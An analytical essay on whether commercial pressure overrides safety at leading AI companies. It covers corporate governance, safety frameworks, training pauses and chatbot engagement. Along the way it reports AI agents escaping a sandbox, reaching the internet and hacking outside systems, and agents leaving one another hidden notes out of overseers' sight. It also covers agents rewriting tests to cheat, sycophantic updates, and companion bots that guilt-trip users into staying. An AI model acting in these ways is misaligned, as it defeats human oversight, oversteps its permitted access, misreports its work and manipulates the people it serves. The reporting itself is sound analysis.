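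The warnings still have some value for safety, because investors who bought shares after reading that Anthropic might put humanity's interests ahead of theirs will struggle to complain if it does. But the warnings don't oblige Anthropic to do so.

Chakravorti thinks AI companies should publish a second prospectus that covers the risks to the public. The idea is appealing, but an ordinary prospectus works because investors can sue over false statements in it. Someone would need a similar right to sue over the public version, or it would soon turn into marketing.

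### Who can enforce a public purpose

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which does not rank the interests that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance. Directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board would almost certainly meet this standard whether it released a risky model after a serious discussion or delayed the model for a year.

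Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. They need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $28 billion at the listing price, but a safety charity could meet the lower threshold by buying roughly 24,000 shares. To win, it would have to show that no sensible person could have struck the balance the directors struck, which is nearly impossible. Someone harmed by a model can't sue on this ground, though they can still claim damages in the ordinary way.

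No court appears to have ever ordered a public benefit corporation to put its purpose ahead of profit. The status allows directors to be careful and protects them from shareholders who object, but it does very little to make reluctant directors careful.

OpenAI differs because a charity controls it. California's attorney general can take disputes over the 2025 agreement to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. This gives the public an enforcer who doesn't own shares. On paper, OpenAI's safety duty is therefore stricter than Anthropic's and easier to enforce from outside, contrary to the two companies' reputations. Enforcement still depends on the attorney general's willingness to confront one of the state's most valuable companies.

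### Meta, Google and xAI

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What directors must weigh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its nonprofit foundation | on safety, only the mission |
| Anthropic | the trust (four) and, in effect, the founders (three) | profit, people affected and the public benefit |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | shareholders' interests |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through its parent Alphabet | shareholders' interests |
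| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | shareholders' interests |

Directors of ordinary companies have more freedom than the last column suggests. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision, and a board can nearly always argue that avoiding a disaster is good for shareholders in the long run. But it can't easily sacrifice profit purely to protect strangers. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who also owned shares in many other companies. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to the rest of the economy, and so to the rest of his portfolio. The judge held that their duty was to shareholders as investors in Meta. In the earlier model's terms, the law does not require directors to raise λ, the company's share of the damage it does.

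Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Control leaves a founder as free to hurry as to be careful. Zuckerberg could delay every Meta model by a year, and no outside shareholder could vote him out. Google also has the profits to pay for a delay. If impatient investors were the main threat to safety, Meta and Google should be the most cautious companies in AI, but hardly anyone thinks they are.

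Such companies can also easily drop internal promises. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a legally independent structure, which Google refused in 2021. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024.

### Looking for a veto

There seems to be no documented case of a safety body overruling the management of a leading AI company. The closest is Altman's dismissal, which was not about safety and was reversed after four days.

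OpenAI has recently held back twice, at some cost. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented both as its own decisions. These decisions are evidence against the view that revenue always overrides safety, but they don't show that anyone could have forced the company to stop.

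It is often unclear who would force an AI company's decision to release or withhold a model. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and the chief executive or a deputy decides whether to release it, although the foundation's committee can step in. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule at Anthropic that sends such decisions to the board.

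A veto can work without being used, because managers who know that a committee will block a model may fix it before the committee meets, and outsiders would never hear about it. The absence of a publicly known veto is therefore only moderate evidence that these bodies are weak. OpenAI has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, and could use it to state how often the committee demanded changes, which would help even without further detail.

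Such a committee also needs employees who will tell it about problems. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak. This is one side of an employment dispute, but the worry is sensible whoever was right, because part-time directors will learn very little from frightened staff.

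A veto can also bring about the opposite of what a mission's guardians want, which the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the "Ben & Jerry's risk" (Fortune, 2026). The ice-cream company had an independent board to protect its social values, and in 2021 it announced that it would stop sales in Israeli settlements. Its owner, Unilever, then sold the Israeli business to a local firm that kept selling there. Something similar nearly happened at OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff. If they had accepted, the nonprofit would have kept its principles but lost most of the people building the technology.

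### Whether revenue pays for safety

Critics argue that the need for capital weakened these protections. OpenAI's history supports them more clearly on limits to profit than on the nonprofit's formal authority. OpenAI removed its cap on profits, and the promise of billions from SoftBank gave it a strong reason to restructure. The nonprofit kept its legal power over the business, and states have since written its power over safety into a binding agreement. But the 2023 crisis damaged the belief that a board could use such power against a popular chief executive.

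Anthropic fits the criticism less well. It raised enormous sums but gave its largest investors non-voting shares. It still faces financial pressure from revenue targets and computing bills, which no voting structure can remove.

The companies reply that only commercial scale can pay for the safety work that matters. Researchers need a very capable model to study how such a model deceives its testers, and training one costs billions of dollars. Musk's $38 million would not cover a day of Anthropic's spending on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. The companies add that commercial success brings influence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

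The argument about cost is convincing but limited. Donors were never going to provide that much money, and governments have not offered to. But that doesn't mean every safety researcher has to work for a company that sells the model, since outside evaluators can study a model if its developer gives them access.

The argument also depends on the effects of the rest of the spending. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year and devotes 5 per cent of it to safety. If its budget doubles and the share stays the same, safety spending rises from $500 million to $1 billion, while everything else rises from $9.5 billion to $19 billion. That is an improvement if the number of safety problems is fixed. If each more capable model brings new problems, safety work has only kept pace, and if the extra spending pushes rivals to go faster, the public may be worse off than before.

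Growth helps safety more clearly if the share spent on safety rises with revenue, or if rivals who would have built the same models anyway adopt the safety findings. Such adoption is plausible because Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is not persuaded. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed, which is largely the opposite of what its founders left OpenAI to achieve.

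## Safety decisions at the leading AI companies

The companies' public decisions are easier to check than opinions about which company is the most dangerous. Critics cite Anthropic's withdrawal of a promise to pause, an OpenAI rule that allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes first, and reports that OpenAI shortened its tests. Defenders cite a model that Anthropic kept off general sale, two pauses in training at OpenAI, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

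Each side picked the cases that suit it, and outsiders rarely hear about warnings that changed nothing. Counting these six decisions therefore can't show which motive "usually" prevails, and premise 4 depends on that. But one can still ask what the company gave up in each case, and whether a company that cared only about money would have done the same.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the safeguards it will have in place before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

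Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became too capable for Anthropic's existing security during training, the company would pause training until the security was ready. It would withdraw a released model that lacked the necessary protection if no stopgap was adequate. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

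Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against foreign governments stealing a model is now on the industry list.

| Situation | 2025 policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards a dangerous model needs | pause training or withdraw the model | no general duty to pause |
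| A close rival has weak safeguards | may lower its own, but must admit the risk and press for regulation | no duty to delay |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | as in the first row | delay until it has a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | as in the first row | delay until it matches them |

The promises in the last two rows cover only models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. They also apply where delay sets a company back least, which is when it has a clear lead or its rivals are being careful too. Anthropic no longer promises anything in the situation in the second row, which is a race.

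Williams and Freund point out that the footnote always made the old promise conditional, but the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and would have had to make an embarrassing public announcement to lower them. Now it starts from weaker requirements and adds to them if others do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened.

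Gan's model of racing gives this argument only partial support. In the model, a company that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. But Gan models three equally careful companies. If Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, its falling behind could do more harm than its pause does good. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic's belief that its competitors are less careful, which is the belief that worried Zarkesh.

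Anthropic also had a technical reason. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explains that it met its existing standard at reasonable cost but that one company might be unable to meet higher ones. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable governments "currently not possible". Although this is a good reason not to promise the safeguards, it is a poor reason to drop the pause, because the old policy already required Anthropic to wait if safeguards weren't ready.

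The best argument for the change is that if admitting a model is dangerous would force the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason not to admit it. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and came round to it partly for this reason. Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treating the change as a breach of trust.

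Anthropic saved little in February because it didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, but it freed itself from a future pause of unknown length. By July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. The policy also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The second change matters more, since a company can consider pausing and then decide not to.

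Both someone who only wanted Anthropic to make money and someone who thought the world needed Anthropic to lead would have supported the February revision.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

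Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. They also objected that the update made previously mandatory tests for political disinformation optional. The clause sounded worse than Anthropic's footnote because OpenAI put it in the main text, but the two exceptions work in much the same way.

Both are flawed because they measure each company's addition to an existing danger. Suppose one reckless company creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and four others relax their safeguards, each adding 2 percentage points. Each of the four can fairly say that its contribution is small compared with the original 10 per cent, but together they have nearly doubled the risk.

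OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, so the clause has saved it no money yet. The clause also has a reasonable basis, since a safeguard does less good when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But it makes OpenAI's caution depend on what the least careful competitor does, as the argument about racing predicts.

OpenAI is now replacing the document that contains this clause, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, continues. That would be stricter than the old framework, which focused on what a model could do once it existed.

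### Shorter tests

The Decoder connected the April 2025 update with reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that month that testers sometimes had days to test a model, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Both accounts could be true. A computer can put ten thousand known questions to a model overnight, so that part of testing doesn't need six months. But it won't find dangers that nobody has thought to ask about, which take people and time to find. Shorter testing would be reassuring if OpenAI also showed that it was discovering fewer serious problems after release.

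Events at OpenAI in 2026 aren't reassuring about whether safety comes before profit. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's AI agents left one another secret notes on a message board for months without its knowledge. The agents later hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI has since admitted that it closely monitored only its riskiest work. It now monitors much more, and the new controls add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training.

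With a fixed amount of computing, a company that needs 20 per cent more for monitoring gets only five-sixths as much training done, the equivalent of losing two months a year. OpenAI could have accepted this loss before the hack but didn't. Perhaps it saw no need, or perhaps nobody wanted to ask for two months of lost training to prevent an accident that had never happened. Either way, profit could dominate safety through the budget, leaving the monitoring too thin without anyone having to overrule a safety team.

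### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

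Anthropic therefore kept its best product off general sale for about two months. The lost sales are hard to see in its revenue, which more than tripled between February and May.

Holding Mythos back may even have helped Anthropic commercially. News that a product is too powerful to sell is very effective advertising, and the selected organisations included some of the world's largest companies, which got an early look at something they might later buy. Anthropic has also been short of computing capacity for part of this year, and a company that can't serve every customer loses little by turning some away.

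Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic therefore had a reason for caution other than publicity, though it may have described the danger a little too broadly.

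A purely commercial company might well have made the same choice. If criminals had used Mythos to rob a bank in its first week on sale, investigators might have traced the attack, and the bank would have had the lawyers to sue Anthropic. The decision shows that Anthropic will delay a product when the risk is real and the delay is short, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would treat a danger to people who can't sue.

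### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at that point, while smaller runs and product work continued.

OpenAI had promised that if a model reached Critical, the highest level of risk in its framework, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported in July. By August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its new model Astra had reached that level for hacking, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had. The written promise to stop seems to have had some effect, six months after Anthropic gave up its own.

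The effect was limited. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra had already launched by 11 September, and that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model reached the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its most advanced training now runs without live internet access.

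Outside experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI earns $15 million in under four hours. The two pauses stopped some of OpenAI's training for about 25 days in total, but the company kept selling its existing models throughout, and its revenue grew by almost half that quarter. Any real loss would come later, if its next models are released after a competitor's.

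Altman's stated reasons for pacing AI development mix safety with business. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he insists that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he also said that the cost would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That confidence is worth a lot of money to OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares.

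Keeping staff was another consideration. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, as saying that OpenAI's effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Computing power was also short, although nobody has shown that OpenAI used the idle training machines to serve customers.

The hack's victims also knew who had attacked them, so λ in the earlier model was high, and even a selfish company would have had reason to act. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put the next month's progress first, but weaker evidence that it gives much weight to harm that has no consequences for the company.

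OpenAI compares well with its closest rival, Anthropic. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them with an internet connection. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies were heading for a stock market listing, so they faced similar pressure, but they reached different conclusions. Anthropic may have had better safeguards. But OpenAI stopped some of its work while Anthropic carried on, which is more convincing evidence that it put safety ahead of profit than stopping when everyone else did would have been.

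OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Six weeks later, it announced a partial remedy in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside groups, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. If one of these groups had been there in September, the public would not have had to rely on OpenAI's word alone that 11 days were enough.

### The Pentagon's terms

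Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but the retaliation put much more at risk. After Trump's order to federal agencies, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also endangered its business with military contractors. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its views. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label while that case continued.

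The refusal also had commercial benefits, but it is hard to believe that anyone planned them. Many people admired the decision, Claude rose to the top of Apple's app charts, and Anthropic's employees would probably have been angry if the company had given in. But Anthropic couldn't have known that its sales would hold up, and it had easier ways to get good publicity than a fight with its own government.

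This is the strongest case against premise 4. The people Anthropic wanted to protect, such as those the government might watch, were mostly not its customers and could hardly have traced the harm to Claude. λ was therefore close to zero, but Anthropic still accepted a serious risk to its business.

Anthropic's refusal had less effect on what the government could buy. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish those limits, if they hold. If they don't, it mainly moved the business to a supplier that gave the government what it wanted.

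### What departing staff can tell

OpenAI lost several people responsible for safety and ethics in 2026. Axios lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. These departures alone are poor evidence that profit overrides safety, since people also leave for more money, a rest or a better job.

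What departing employees say is useful evidence of how AI companies treat safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had much more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which may have influenced his criticism, but OpenAI could easily disprove his claim about computing power with figures if it were false.

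Jacob Coxon made a gentler complaint in September 2026, saying that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but that competition made it hard to protect. Anthropic generally responds to critics by saying that its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed.

Both men described too little computing power and too little time, both again matters of budget. Neither described an executive reading a warning and deciding to ignore it for money.

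Accounts from employees who resigned can be good evidence that something happened, especially when they include a date, a sum or a name that the company could dispute, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Suppose 200 people work on safety at a company and 20 of them think it is reckless. If eight of the 20 resigned and spoke out, while satisfied people who left said nothing, the public would hear eight critics and no defenders, even though nine in ten of the safety staff disagreed with the critics. The people who stay are not neutral either, since most of them own shares in the company.

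A company could correct for this by letting an outsider survey all its safety staff anonymously and publish the results. It would be useful to ask staff whether they ever wanted more time before a launch and didn't get it.

### Cheating by AI agents

If commercial pressure determined how safe AI is, companies under similar pressure should produce similarly safe models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, compares models from different companies. One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, for example by secretly rewriting the test when asked to repair a program.

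Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Grok cheated more than sixty times as often as Astra, although the companies compete for many of the same customers, so the market evidently leaves a company a lot of room to do better or worse.

But the highest figure, 62.8 per cent, belongs to Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model. The gap between Google's two models covers almost nine-tenths of the range in these results. Both models have the same owners, chief executive and rivals, so none of those can explain the gap. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, and Google may have a commercial reason to spend less on correcting its faults. Or Flash may cheat because it is a weaker model and can't do the task honestly. The tracker's results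 are consistent with both explanations.

Customers also notice cheating. A bank that pays for working software and gets a faked test will complain or leave, so every company has a commercial reason to lower the figure. Astra's 0.8 per cent is impressive engineering, but OpenAI did not have to sacrifice anything to create public demand for it. The figures cannot show how much a company would give up to prevent harm to people who are not its customers.

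### Limited and unlimited costs

| Decision | Cost or saving | Reason given | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | avoids a future delay of unknown length | pausing alone could make the world less safe | protecting its market position |
| OpenAI adds a clause on rivals | may use weaker safeguards later | a rival would already have raised the risk | keeping up with that rival |
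| OpenAI shortens its tests | weeks saved before each launch | automation is faster | launch dates |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | about two months of general sales | hacking ability | publicity, scarce computing |
| OpenAI pauses twice | about 25 days of some training, then 20 per cent more computing for parts of it | safeguards had fallen behind | reputation, staff, scarce computing |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | federal business, and a threat to much more | surveillance and autonomous weapons | goodwill of staff and customers |

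The Pentagon case shows that revenue doesn't have strict priority at Anthropic, and the pauses make it unlikely that it does at OpenAI. There is also little sign so far that careful companies lose out to less careful ones. OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the quarter when it paused, and Anthropic's more than tripled in the months around its refusal. The critics' case would be much stronger if a company had lost half its customers after being careful, but there doesn't seem to be an example yet.

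The claim that profit overrides safety through company budgets has better support. The reports of shorter tests, the limited monitoring before the hack and Leike's complaint about computing power all involve safety work that had to rely on whatever resources the rest of the company left over. Most of this evidence is about OpenAI, and some of it is more than a year old.

The record also gives moderate support to dominance by weight, the sense on which the argument's conclusion depends. Except in the Pentagon case, the sacrifices the companies accepted were small or expected to end. Anthropic withdrew the one promise that could have made it fall out of the race, before anyone had called on it to keep that promise. OpenAI now makes the same argument. In a 30 November proposal for shared limits on AI, it said its pause hurt its competitive position and warned that a company holding back alone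 can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Some of that reluctance may come from a company's belief that it must lead rather than from money, so the support for the claim is moderate. That support would be much weaker if a leading company stopped training for several months while a rival with an equally good model continued.

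## Chatbots built to keep people using them

Training pauses and military contracts show how AI companies treat catastrophic risks, but Varoufakis's prediction is about consumer products. He expects AI assistants to keep people company in good and bad moments until users develop a "neuro-dependence" that makes leaving painful. If he is right, the first signs should appear in the chatbots that people already use for advice and company.

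### From approval to revenue

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w in the total and quality has weight 1 − w, the honest answer gets 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3w.

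The chatbot flatters users once w is above 0.4, even if nobody at the company wants it to. If w starts at 0.3 and two separate changes each add 0.08, neither causes flattery alone, but together they do, because they raise w to 0.46.

Time spent using a chatbot matters at a later stage, when companies test new versions on small groups of users and can keep the one people return to most often. Memory of past conversations also encourages people to return, because it is easier to confide in an assistant that already has details of their lives, such as a divorce.

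How much a company gains from users' attachment to its chatbot depends on how it charges. Suppose each message costs 1 cent to answer. A subscriber paying $20 a month leaves the company $15 if she sends 500 messages and $5 if she sends 1,500, so it has a reason to keep her subscribed but not to keep her chatting. That incentive is closer to lock-in. If advertisers pay 2 cents a message instead, the extra 1,000 messages add $10 to the company's profit, so it gains when she spends more time chatting.

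### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

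OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release, when some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. But the standard tests, which didn't measure flattery, looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

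The episode looks much more like a side effect than a plan to make people dependent. But the quick withdrawal is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems, because the flattery was so crude that users were mocking it, and a model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use.

Later reporting is less favourable to OpenAI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version. It also reported that, in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal by building dependence, though setting the goal is not an instruction to do so.

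Some users had become so attached to GPT-4o that when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying subscribers. This is the closest example so far of the painful separation that Varoufakis expects, and OpenAI earned subscriptions from it. But OpenAI would have kept the model if it depended on that attachment, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

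### Companion apps and Meta's rules

The intention is plainer in companion apps, which offer people an artificial friend or partner. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects users' own accounts of addiction. One describes a message about "the love that we shared", which an app showed to people who were about to delete their accounts. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for writing that message.

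Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In about two in five of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something else to tell them. In experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because users were curious or angry. One of the apps never tried to delay users, so a company can sell a companion app that doesn't.

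In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, described such examples as errors and removed them. In May, 28 states had already complained to Meta about reports that its chatbot exposed children to sexually explicit content, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025).

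The document shows what Meta was willing to tolerate, but not its motive. Reuters reported some evidence of the motive, citing two unnamed people who said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If they are right, Zuckerberg saw safety as an obstacle to getting people to use the product.

### Meta's settlement over social media

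Meta's settlement with the states concerns Facebook and Instagram, not its chatbots. The states accused Meta of designing the two platforms to addict children, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In August 2026, in the second week of a trial in California, Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. Meta would pay another $5 billion if other major social media companies adopted comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval when Fortune (2026) described it two days later.

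The guaranteed sum averages $1.2 billion a year, or about two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The product changes matter more. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts, all of which reduce the time children spend on the platforms.

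Meta would pay more if its rivals became safer, so it seems to think a common rule is worth several billion dollars. Without one, a child who reaches the limit on Instagram can spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. Meta's willingness to pay supports the argument that restraint costs companies much less when their competitors share it.

The settlement is relevant to chatbots mainly because Meta has long experience holding people's attention and now has an AI assistant it could apply that experience to.

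### Lawsuits over deaths

Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, faced the first of the well-known lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the start-up's founders, agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others. The court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

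Kentucky sued Character.AI the same week. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case from a state. According to the Tennessee Attorney General, the company has since entered bankruptcy, and a coalition of states has intervened in the proceedings to protect its users and their intimate conversations.

The suits against OpenAI are ongoing. In February 2026, a California judge grouped 12 of them in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' petition, included in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through a memory full of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and a habit of prolonging conversations. These are almost exactly the features that Varoufakis's theory would lead one to look for.

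By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

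Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. But they also cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to build dependence.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the deaths. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) also quotes the company calling his death "a tragedy".

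Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots cause such harm. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have died by suicide whatever it wrote to them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

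The lawsuits could still settle what OpenAI intended. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of stored data and to question witnesses from the company. Any messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed keeping lonely people talking may come out, as should any that show they worried about dependence and tried to reduce it.

### What flattery does to people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment so far, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

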